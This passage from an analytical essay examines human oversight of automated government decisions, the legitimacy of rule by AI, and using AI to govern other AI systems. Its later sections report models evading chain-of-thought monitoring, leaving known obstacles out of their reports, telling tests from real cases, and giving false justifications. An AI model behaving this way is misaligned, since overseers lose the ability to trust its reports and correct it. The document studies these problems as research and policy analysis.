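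The comparison shows that people gave a machine no special trust, but this is weaker reassurance than it seems, because a reviewer who defers equally to machines and experts will still approve many wrong outputs. In an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The participants followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one. They worked in the private sector, but their task resembled that of an official using a risk score.

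Evidence from a real public office is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse see a risk score for each family. A technical fault, unnoticed at the time, made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, whereas the Dutch officials saw a high score without any reasons for it.

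Review therefore seems to work when the reviewer has independent information about the case. An agency can measure how well its review works by slipping known errors into the reviewers' caseload and counting how many they catch. It can also have officials decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output, then investigate the cases where their decisions differ from it.

### What European law requires

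Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give this person the necessary training, authority and support. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits.

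These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The Act also has a gap, because its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people. The Dutch model would probably count as AI, but Robodebt's averaging probably would not.

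Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. This applies to simple software as well as AI. A state can still authorise such decisions through a law that includes suitable safeguards, and many benefit systems can use this exception.

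Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, agencies could try to avoid it by adding a token reviewer. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency Schufa that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, a benefits agency could not avoid Article 22 by having an official sign whatever the risk model recommends, though courts would have to decide how much an official can rely on the model before the article applies.

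### Who takes the blame

Some critics believe that nominal oversight is worse than none. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. Requiring oversight then makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and moves responsibility from the agency and its supplier to a junior official. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this official a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting a system, that it suits the task and that the proposed oversight works in tests.

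The Dutch case supports the criticism, since an official handled each high-risk file and this did not protect the families any better. Allegheny County is evidence against applying the criticism to every case, because staff there did catch errors. Green's proposal fits both cases, because it would permit Allegheny's arrangement and reject the Dutch one. It would also take time and money, which agencies often automate to save.

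### The record of human bureaucracies

Defenders of automation can fairly point out that governments also make errors at scale without it. The Venice Commission compares the Dutch scandal with two others that involved no algorithm. Norway's welfare administration misapplied European law for years and wrongly demanded repayment from people who had travelled abroad. Some went to prison for fraud they had not committed, because prosecutors and courts, including the Supreme Court, largely relied on the agency's reading of the law. In Ireland, the state unlawfully charged elderly care residents for almost three decades, despite repeated doubts about whether the charges were legal.

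Software can at least leave a better record of its errors than a human official, whose misjudgments from prejudice or fatigue may leave no trace. After the Australian government conceded the Amato case, it could identify the averaged debts in its systems, and it announced refunds within about six months. The Dutch ministry worked from incomplete files and parents' recollections, and took until early 2026 to finish assessing who had suffered harm.

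Norway and Ireland also show that a human bureaucracy can behave like a single system when everyone relies on the same interpretation. An agency that automates may have little independent judgement to lose. But it will lose what remains, such as a clerk's decision to ring an employer for a payslip, unless it keeps some people whose job is to reach their own view of a case.

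## Whether rule by AI could be legitimate

An AI system would be a good administrator if nobody could buy its decisions, it made fewer mistakes than any ministry, and somebody corrected the mistakes it did make, but it might still lack the right to give people orders. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) divides that right into two parts. A state has authority if its commands create a moral duty to obey, and legitimacy if the way it arrived at those commands makes it morally permissible to enforce them. If the state taxes people to rebuild a highway, its authority determines whether they ought to pay, and its legitimacy determines whether it may punish those who refuse.

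### The magical decision box

The clearest results-based case for AI rule is a thought experiment in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020). A society discovers a box of unknown origin that returns policies when people give it goals, constraints and information. In rigorous tests, it achieves those goals far better than human experts do, and nobody has found a major error. But nobody can work out how it reasons, even afterwards. Sætra asks whether the society should use it.

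Sætra's argument for using it has three premises:

- A society should judge policies by its own fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those are.
- It should adopt the policies that come out best by that standard.
- AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies in certain areas of science, engineering, and complex social and economic policy.

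If all three premises are true, AI should have the power to make policy in those areas. Sætra assumes the third premise for the sake of argument and says readers can disregard the paper until that premise comes true. His main example is the AI Economist, a system that designed taxes for a simulated economy, raising productivity and reducing inequality.

He then considers objections about participation, opacity and accountability. On participation, he replies that few people help to make policy now, and that AI rule would exclude everyone equally from the details while leaving them equally free to debate society's direction. A debate about values might also be easier to join than one about tax schedules. People could judge an opaque system by its results, much as politicians judge economists whose methods they can't follow. For accountability, he would hold the makers responsible or create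 a human council to set the system's direction and supervise it. He concludes that the objections do not rule out government by AI, provided that people choose society's goals democratically and can monitor the system, intervene and fall back on something else if it fails.

The reply about opacity is the weakest of these. Sætra argues that a decision is transparent if nobody hides the method or the inputs, even if people struggle to understand how they led to the decision. By that standard, the ministry could explain its decision to a firm that lost the road tender by sending it the billions of numbers that make up the model, even if the firm couldn't work out from them why it lost. Similarly, the council could see that road deaths had fallen but might not notice that the system had achieved this by neglecting something nobody measured.

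Sætra's argument also depends heavily on the box's unknown origin. He says that no group would have grounds to object to a box that no human had made, whereas real systems reflect the values of their designers, most of whom work for profit. His thought experiment therefore leaves out one of people's main reasons for distrusting government by AI.

### Decisions that people cannot follow

Danaher starts from the same opacity but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by leaving less room for both. He compares the result to an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space. The workers know this saves room, but they can't find anything unless the software gives them a route.

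Danaher thinks it is not enough for a tax authority to tell people that its system picks out likely evaders. In his view, people need not know every detail, but respecting them as moral equals requires letting them examine the factors that lead the state to coerce them. He sees three obstacles to building systems that allow this: commercial and official secrecy, learned rules that the software's programmers can't explain, and layers of interdependent programs.

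Parliaments could remove much of the secrecy by law. The other obstacles have changed since Danaher wrote in 2016, because current AI systems can give reasons in plain language and answer questions about them. Those reasons may still be wrong, as when the CV-screening models produced false justifications for decisions that an improper request had reversed. People therefore couldn't be sure that the reasons they were given were the real ones.

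A defender of AI rule could say that opacity matters only because it may conceal problems such as prejudice or an unlawful motive, and that little harm would remain if auditors could rule those out by testing the system's decisions. Danaher partly agrees. He accepts that automated systems might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do, and on his mixed view of legitimacy, a large enough gain in fairness and results could outweigh the loss of understanding.

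### Knowing best and being in charge

Estlund's objection would apply even to a system that everybody understood. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognizing them. But he denies that their knowledge gives them a right to rule, and calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than the patient, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

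Most citizens have never consented to their government, so Estlund needs another basis for its power. He proposes that a justification for coercion must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, which excludes views that are, for example, crazy or vicious. On this view, even if the pope had direct access to God's will, the state could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists, because atheism is a reasonable view whether or not it is true.

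In Estlund's view, democracy passes this test and also tends to produce better decisions than chance. Without that advantage, a coin toss would do just as well, since it is equally fair and much easier to run. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth. Even a more accurate method would lack this authority if reasonable people could reject it.

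In an exchange published by Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund applied the test to economists, arguing that reasonable citizens could suspect that highly educated people share some unidentified trait that distorts their moral judgement. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also thought that Estlund's test came close to assuming the democracy it was meant to defend. This second criticism has some force, because much depends on which views count as reasonable. In *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agreed that majorities boss people too and that some bosses are legitimate, but denied that knowing best is what makes them legitimate.

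The philosopher Jason Brennan, whose reply appears in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, agrees that expertise alone does not entitle anyone to power. He argues instead that uninformed and irrational voters should not have power over others. This avoids the fallacy but does little to justify rule by AI, because showing that some voters are unfit to rule does not show that a machine may replace them. And if fitness meant matching the best available decision-maker, everyone would be unfit once an AI made better decisions than any person, including the voters Brennan considers competent.

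AI avoids some of the usual objections to rule by experts, or epistocracy. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (Donahue, 2025) argues that the most popular ones do not apply to it. For instance, an AI system does not belong to a privileged class of graduates, and citizens who obey it need not accept that their neighbours are wiser than they are. But citizens can still distrust the company that trained the system. The system's expertise is also much easier to test on some questions than on others. Engineers can check a traffic forecast by counting cars, but nobody can check in this way whether the system is right about what people owe to future generations, because the examiners would disagree about the correct answer. Estlund's objection is therefore weak on technical questions, where nearly everybody could accept the system's expertise, and strong on moral ones.

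### The comparison with courts and central banks

Supporters of AI rule can point out that people already obey unelected bodies whose reasoning they don't understand. Few citizens could follow a constitutional judgment or a central bank's model of inflation. Danaher answers that this deference is a compromise that societies should overcome if they can, and that data-mining technology may widen the gap between experts and everybody else. This doesn't defeat the comparison, because if the compromise is acceptable for interest rates, critics of AI rule still need to explain why it would be unacceptable for an AI system.

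The explanation is that other experts can expose these bodies' mistakes, and elected politicians can change the arrangements under which they work. Most citizens can't assess a court's reasoning, but other lawyers can, and dissenting judges often publish their disagreement. Parliament can change the law that the court applied. A central bank usually has a narrow task, such as keeping inflation near a published target, and its governor has to explain any failure to elected politicians.

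A much more capable AI system would weaken these checks. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed rulers and ruled to have comparable minds. Rost sets out six conditions for acceptable authority:

- legitimacy
- accountability
- corrigibility, or being open to correction
- non-domination, or freedom from arbitrary power
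- subsidiarity, or leaving decisions to the most local level that can handle them
- institutional resilience

Rost applies these six to existing unelected institutions and then to a superintelligent authority, which fails four. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that people who regard one another as equals give authority on conditions. It adds that nobody would seem qualified to resist a judgement that everyone considered superintelligent, so people's deference would become blind.

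The comparison therefore supports some uses of AI but not others. A system that set interest rates to meet a target fixed by parliament could have much the same claim to legitimacy as a central bank, as long as economists could follow its work and parliament could take the task away. That claim weakens as the system takes on more tasks and fewer people can tell when it is wrong.

### The value of self-government

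In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman imagines an AI "algocrat" that governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. He argues that if it governed reliably better than people and were safe from manipulation, those who value democracy only for its results would, to be consistent, have to accept a moral duty to hand over power.

Lechterman thinks another popular defence of democracy may also fail. It holds that democracy expresses social equality, because giving some people more power implies that they are wiser or matter more than others. But the algocrat would not be a member of society or demand the privileges of a king, so everybody would be equal beneath it. In practice, someone has to own and maintain the machine, as Albania's experience with AKSHI shows, so a human hierarchy could easily return. A perfect system would escape this practical objection.

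A third defence is that people have an interest in making their own laws. Without that role, they might feel alienated from their society even when every law served them well. Donahue adds that rule by AI would deny a people adequate opportunity to build a record of moral achievement together. For example, two countries might end the same injustice, one after decades of campaigning and argument, the other by its AI system's decree. The victims would be equally free in both, but only the first country's people would have changed their minds and laws themselves.

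The strongest reply is that the victims might have been free decades earlier under the AI system. They would have good reason to care more about that than about their neighbours' moral record, and Lechterman concedes that many people might accept less self-government in return for much less injustice. An ordinary voter's share in governing is also tiny. These points show that self-government does not outweigh everything else, though it may still have considerable value. A people gives up very little self-government by delegating road maintenance, but nearly all of it by losing the power to choose its own laws. According to the University of Oslo, Sætra concludes that those who care about human involvement in politics may need new and stronger arguments for it.

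### People set the goals and AI chooses the means

Sætra's conditions amount to a division of labour in which people decide what kind of society they want and AI works out how to get there. Choices about means also involve values, as when deciding how to spend a small budget. This weakens the division's apparent answer to most of the objections, which is that people keep control of moral questions while the machine handles technical ones.

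Suppose a parliament gives an AI system €60 million and tells it to prevent early deaths. The money will pay for one of three programmes. All the figures are invented.

| Programme | Lives saved | Extra years per person | Total years gained | Total with later years discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care for newborns | 40 | 75 | 3,000 | about 1,200 |
| Heart screening for older people | 300 | 8 | 2,400 | about 2,160 |
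| Ambulances for poor rural districts | 150 | 15 | 2,250 | about 1,830 |

Three programmes each serve the goal that parliament set. Screening saves the most lives, care for newborns gains the most years of life, and ambulances do the most for the districts where people die youngest. An AI cannot determine which of these parliament meant, however intelligent it is.

The last column shows how a technical setting can hide a value judgement. Economists often count future benefits for less than present ones. Here the first year each person gains counts in full, and each later year counts 3 per cent less than the one before. This discounting moves care for newborns from first place to last. A minister who saw only the final recommendation would not know that it depended on how highly a year of life in 2080 is valued.

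Sætra recognises that technical questions are also political, which is why he calls his proposal a technocracy. One remedy would be to make the system report every case in which a different value would change its recommendation, so that parliament could choose. That would work well for the example above, but a national budget contains thousands of such choices, and whoever decides which of them parliament sees has considerable power over the outcome. If the system makes that selection, it is helping to set the goals. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, expect this kind of drift even without a rogue AI. If a system is much better than people at carrying out tasks, people will be tempted to let it choose the tasks and eventually set society's priorities.

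It is also unclear which people should set the goals. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine whether experts or the public should choose an AI system's values. They think the better argument for public choice is that it could prevent illegitimate coercion. The argument works only if the system's values coerce its users, that coercion would be illegitimate, and democratic choice would solve the problem where expert choice would not. The first condition is doubtful for a chatbot, because somebody who dislikes its values can usually stop using it, but a system that sets taxes plainly meets it.

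The case for having parliament set the goals and AI choose the means is most convincing when parliament can express the goal as a number and settle the main trade-offs in advance, as it can for inflation. When people disagree mainly about the trade-offs, an AI that chooses the means also makes many of the political decisions.

### AI as a mediator

AI could instead help people make their own decisions. Lechterman discusses two ambitious versions. The physicist César Hidalgo has suggested giving every citizen a personal bot that would learn their views and negotiate laws with other people's bots. The writer Jamie Susskind imagines a "data democracy" that would infer what people want from their purchases, travel and online activity. But some of this data, such as late-night scrolling, may reveal impulses better than considered wishes. Both schemes also neglect public debate, in which people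 hear objections and sometimes change their minds. *Building Political Superintelligence* argues for AI that informs citizens and represents them faithfully, under effective public control.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested a system for debate that they named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) describes their experiments, in which more than 5,700 people in Britain discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

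Each member of a small group first wrote an opinion in private. One language model drafted several statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the system used their criticisms to write a new version. The software did not chair a meeting, and the members did not have to talk to one another.

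Participants preferred the AI's statement to one that a human mediator wrote from the same opinions 56 per cent of the time. They also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after the process. The revised statements gave critics in the minority more weight than their numbers alone would have. The researchers got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly that reflected the British population.

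The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the experiment does not show that the system outperforms a professional mediator. The statements also had no legal force. In a real budget negotiation, people would have reason to exaggerate their demands, and a bland statement that pleases everybody might not settle the hard choice. The system did not check facts, so a group could converge on a false belief.

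Later work suggests that the public may be less enthusiastic than the participants were. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. Respondents were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by people, and expected it to be of lower quality. Part of the difference may be that they were judging a description, whereas the British participants had used a working system. But if the use of AI discourages many people from joining an assembly, the assembly will represent the public less well.

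It also matters whether the results are binding. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* treats AI-assisted group judgements as a way for people to discover what they think and warns that making them binding would be disempowering. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* raises the opposite worry, that many schemes make democracy more deliberative without making it more powerful. Lazar and Pascal distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control, since whoever asks for input decides where it is welcome. Both worries can be met if an elected body must respond publicly to the assembly's statement but can reject it.

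### What people accept

Surveys have found considerable support for AI in politics. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Lechterman reports support from 51 per cent of Europeans, more than 75 per cent of Chinese respondents, 40 per cent of Americans and 31 per cent of Britons. The question proposed replacing only some parliamentarians, so support for the idea does not imply support for government by AI. It may also have reflected a low opinion of politicians. The survey predates ChatGPT, and most respondents had little experience of such systems.

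People view rule by AI less favourably in experiments that compare specific arrangements. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, asked 572 people to assess decisions by EU politicians, by AI alone, or by both together. Respondents rated the process and its results the same whether politicians decided alone or with AI, but they tended to regard AI as illegitimate when it decided alone. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*, a study of 703 Israelis during the country's dispute over judicial reform, found more support on the left than on the right. People in such a dispute may judge AI partly by who would lose power to it.

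People's behaviour can differ from their survey answers. The Israeli study mentions a Polish system that recommends how to allocate resources to increase employment. Clerks are supposed to review its recommendations but question fewer than 1 per cent of them. The clerks accept the system in a sense, though this could be because they trust it, lack time or fear being blamed.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) defines legitimacy sociologically, as a widespread belief among those subject to power that its exercise is rightful. On this view, even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis. Social media companies gave people new ways to speak and organise, yet the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules. Meta created an Oversight Board that reviews its moderation decisions and publishes reasons. Abiri thinks such a body can justify how a company uses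 its power, but cannot justify the company having that power.

Abiri proposes three principles for the law. Integration means making the rules for AI in institutions that the public already treats as authoritative. Familiarity means presenting rules and reasons in forms that people in that country recognise. Contestation means guaranteeing an impartial second look, which requires a working right of appeal. If a system can't explain each decision, the authority should at least publish stable principles for it and send people a short letter giving reasons when the consequences are serious. Albania's virtual minister would do badly on integration, since the government announced the title before any law provided for it.

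These are sensible requirements, and a government could adopt them without settling any philosophical dispute. But people can be mistaken in believing that power is rightful. Propaganda can produce that belief, and a persuasive AI system might too. Estlund's question also remains for the people who disagree, because approval from three-quarters of survey respondents gives the other quarter no reason to obey. A parliamentary vote after open debate gives them more reason, because they had a chance to argue against the system and can still campaign to remove it.

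## Using AI systems to govern other AI systems

Some objections to rule by AI are much weaker when an AI governs another AI rather than people. Nobody owes a language model a justification it can accept, and it has no share in self-government to lose. The public still has a stake, because deciding how much testing a model needs also means deciding how much risk other people will bear.

### Why human overseers may need AI

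AI can outpace the people who test it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network to measure hacking ability. An OpenAI model solved it the first time the institute ran it, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. AI progress may also be speeding up, because AI systems now do part of the research. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had unusual access to Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

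The volume of material is also a problem. According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), human review has not kept pace with machine-written text, so teams increasingly use a second language model, the "judge", to assess the first one's output. Governments are also short of the expertise this work requires. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore proposes private auditors with deep access to companies' non-public information, so that the public doesn't have to rely on the state's technical capacity or on companies "grading their own homework". Those auditors would face the same pace and volume, and would probably use AI too.

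Caputo points out that governments have always responded to new technology with new tools, such as the telegraph, which helped them coordinate distant officials. Unlike the telegraph, an AI system can do the research, analysis and writing that make up much of governance, so it can help design the institutions that will control it.

### Five tasks and the human part in each

One of the tasks is reviewing safety cases. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is within an acceptable limit. The table shows how people and AI might divide this task and four others.

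| Task | What an AI system could do | What a person would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Setting risk thresholds | Study earlier models and propose the test score at which a full safety evaluation must start | How much risk is acceptable, and whether to adopt the proposal |
| Allocating tests | Predict where dangers are likeliest and direct the testing team there | The budget, and any very large shift between dangers |
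| Reviewing safety cases | Check that each claim has evidence, and look for gaps and contradictions | Whether the argument justifies releasing the model |
| Monitoring compliance | Read logs and incident reports and pick out likely breaches | Whether there was a breach, and the penalty |
| Deciding access to computing power | Sort requests and identify suspicious ones | Who has a right to access, and appeals against refusal |

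Most of this work belongs at step 1 or 2 of the ladder, where AI advises or drafts. Allocating tests could move to step 3 because a manager can reverse a poor allocation the following week, whereas the release of a dangerous model may be irreversible.

AI could help both build and check safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes one tool to help developers build a case, another to check that it is complete and compliant, and a registry to store approved versions for regulators and auditors. This would save much clerical work. But a complete case can still be wrong, and a checking tool built on the same model as the building tool may miss the same flaws in an argument. People can still review safety cases themselves when they have access to them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports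 an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its models were not capable of scheming, or secretly pursuing aims of their own. The review was possible because the company had published the argument.

### What administrative law would ask of an AI

In 2025, Caputo proposed treating an AI system used in governance somewhat as American law treats an expert agency. The legal doctrines that apply to agencies limit what they may decide and control how they must decide it.

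The intelligible principle limits the power Congress can hand over. In a 1928 case that Caputo cites, the Supreme Court let the president adjust tariffs because Congress had stated that the purpose was to equalise production costs at home and abroad. An AI system would similarly need a specific goal and a limited scope. American courts have accepted principles as vague as acting in "the public interest". Human officials interpret such phrases using professional habits and a sense of what the public will tolerate. An AI system might interpret them in unexpected ways, so its instructions should be stricter than the courts require.

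Under the major questions doctrine, an agency must show that Congress clearly authorised it to decide a question of great economic or political significance. In 2022 the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on a general clause in an old statute to shift electricity generation away from coal. Under a similar rule, an AI system would have no power over major questions that its instructions don't address. Caputo suggests reserving critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI for people, or for AI under significant human instruction and oversight. Somebody would still have to recognise which questions are major. In the American system, a judge does so after somebody sues. If the AI system sorted the questions itself, it would control the limit on its own power, so its principals would have to list the reserved questions in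 advance. Caputo also mentions a 2024 ruling in which the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes that empower them. By the same logic, an AI system should not make the final decision about what its mandate covers.

Other doctrines concern how an agency reasons. A court judges a decision by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, and ignores better ones its lawyers think of later. In "hard look" review, the court also asks whether the agency considered the evidence and the obvious alternatives. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected a decision by the road safety agency to drop a rule that cars must have airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had not explained why it did not simply require airbags, a gap the judges could see without being engineers. An AI system would have to record its reasons, its evidence and the options it rejected before its decision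 took effect, and a reviewer would look for similar gaps.

Under notice and comment, an agency must publish a draft rule, invite objections and answer the important ones. In 1977 an appeals court refused to enforce a food safety rule against a producer of smoked whitefish because the agency had not disclosed its scientific data or answered the objection that the required heating would ruin the product. Caputo would require AI systems to consider human comments and answer them rationally, partly to obtain local knowledge, such as what the whitefish producers knew and the regulators did not, and partly for legitimacy.

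Due process entitles people to notice and some kind of hearing before an agency takes away something important. Since a 1976 case about disability benefits, American courts have decided how much of a hearing is required by weighing what the person could lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce mistakes, and what it would cost the government. Caputo expects due process to matter for computing power, which may become essential to modern life. ChatGPT already uses software called a router to decide how much computing each request gets. A user who gets a quick answer to a trivial question loses little and needs no hearing, but a small company could go bankrupt if an AI system cuts off its access for suspected misuse, so it should get the reasons and a decision by a person.

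### A threshold from instruction to sign-off

Caputo thinks it could be reasonable to let an AI system decide when a company must run a comprehensive risk evaluation, though an accountable person might still have to accept or reject the result.

A company trains a new model version every few weeks. A full evaluation of biological risk takes its specialists a month, so the company first gives each version a short screening test, scored out of 100. It asks an AI system to propose the score that should trigger the full evaluation. The instruction would need to be more specific than "keep our models safe." It would need to state that a full evaluation must start before a model could substantially help a novice make a pathogen, that the system may propose a score but may not alter the screening test, and how bad a missed danger is compared with an unnecessary evaluation.

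The system then studies 60 earlier versions. The company had fully evaluated all of them and found five dangerous.

| Trigger score | Full evaluations | Unnecessary evaluations | Dangerous versions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 60 | 15 | 11 | 1 |
| 50 | 27 | 22 | 0 |

If the company considers one missed danger as bad as 20 unnecessary evaluations, the three options are as bad as 45, 31 and 22 unnecessary evaluations in total, so the system should propose a score of 50. If a miss is only as bad as five unnecessary evaluations, the totals are 15, 16 and 22, and the best score is 70. The arithmetic is easy to delegate, but a person has to choose the number 20, because it is a judgement about how much danger the public should face to save the company time.

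The company publishes the draft with its data. An outside biologist objects that the screening test uses only written questions, while the newest models can also interpret photographs of laboratory equipment. The system must revise its proposal or explain in writing why the objection does not matter. It is not allowed to change the test, so it recommends that people change it and proposes a trigger of 45 until they do. A named executive receives the proposal, along with the table, objections and replies, then adopts it, rejects it or sends it back. If the threshold later proves too high, investigators can tell whether the error lay in the instruction, the analysis or the approval.

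This procedure would be an improvement even if a human analyst did the work. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi writes that Anthropic gathers plenty of data on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold but ultimately decides marginal cases on "vibes". He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, but wants the company to state what number would have triggered the next threshold. Under an intelligible principle, the company would have to state that number before the results came in.

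### Where the comparison with agencies fails

Administrative law binds public bodies, but Caputo's worked examples are set mainly inside private companies, where no legislature writes the instructions and no court reviews the reasons. If a company adopted the doctrines voluntarily, its managers would set the principle, run the system and judge the outcome. Outside reviewers can help only as far as the company lets them. For example, METR said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

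Agencies are also open to pressures that do not affect software. A company can sue an agency, but it would have to sue whoever operates an AI system. An agency's staff come from different universities and earlier jobs, and some of them will object, resign or talk to a journalist when the agency goes wrong, whereas a thousand copies of one model lack that variety. Congress can cut an agency's budget, and it could also stop paying for an AI system, but a regulator that had dismissed its human specialists would then have nobody to do the work. For the threat to remain credible, the regulator would have to keep enough specialists to manage for a while without the system.

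The doctrine of true reasons is the hardest to transfer. Regulators need to know why a system failed before they can judge whether a company's remedy will work. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that a generative AI asked to explain itself is likely to give an answer that is plausible but not necessarily true. Human agencies also give such answers. In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected as contrived the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. Internal documents had shown that officials wanted the question first and looked for a justification afterwards.

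Besides research into how models work internally, Caputo suggests monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades such monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests. OpenAI also found that its newest models more often omit known obstacles when they report on their work. Hard look review depends on a complete record, and a reviewer may not notice an obstacle that the system left out.

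A reviewer can check an AI system in a way that no court can check an agency, by giving it the same file again with one fact changed. If the system's stated reason for rejecting a safety case was missing test data, and it still rejects the case after the data are added, that reason was false or incomplete. The check works less well if the system can tell a test from a real case, and OpenAI saw more signs of that ability in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the model before it.

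Notice and comment also conflicts with the main argument for using AI, which is speed, because people need weeks to understand a draft and write an objection. A company that trains a new model every month can't hold a three-month consultation on each one. It could consult on the general rule, let the system apply it quickly, and reopen the consultation when the system proposes to depart from the rule. Caputo calls the whole analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law does not fit many of the problems of governing AI.

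### How well AI judges safety research

Whether to delegate also depends on how good the systems are. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from poor ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart.

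The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researcher in 60 per cent of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77 per cent of the time. The remaining models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, with the lowest at about 41 per cent. Even the top score could be partly luck, because if all 19 models had guessed at random, there would be a roughly even chance that the best of them reached about 60 per cent. But Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it was allowed to reason for longer, and made a similar gain when it scored proposals one at a time, which suggests some real ability.

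Some of the mistakes would matter in regulation. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared one. A developer who knew this could get a weak safety case rated too highly by answering every item on the regulator's form.

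Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap, because Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

In the online discussion of *TASTE*, readers objected that the researchers could talk to one another while the models could not. One author agreed that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed.

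*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar pattern using a different method. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals, which six models wrote using only literature available in 2025, with papers that people published in 2026. Experts who did not know which were which rated the AI proposals closest to the papers in presentation and furthest behind them in expected success. Good presentation makes a weak plan harder for a reviewer to spot.

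AI does much better when it can measure its own progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods reduced all ten significantly. Together, these results count against Caputo's suggestion that AI may be better than people at deciding where a limited team of testers should look, because that task is more like choosing between research proposals than improving a score.

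### Teams in which nobody is responsible

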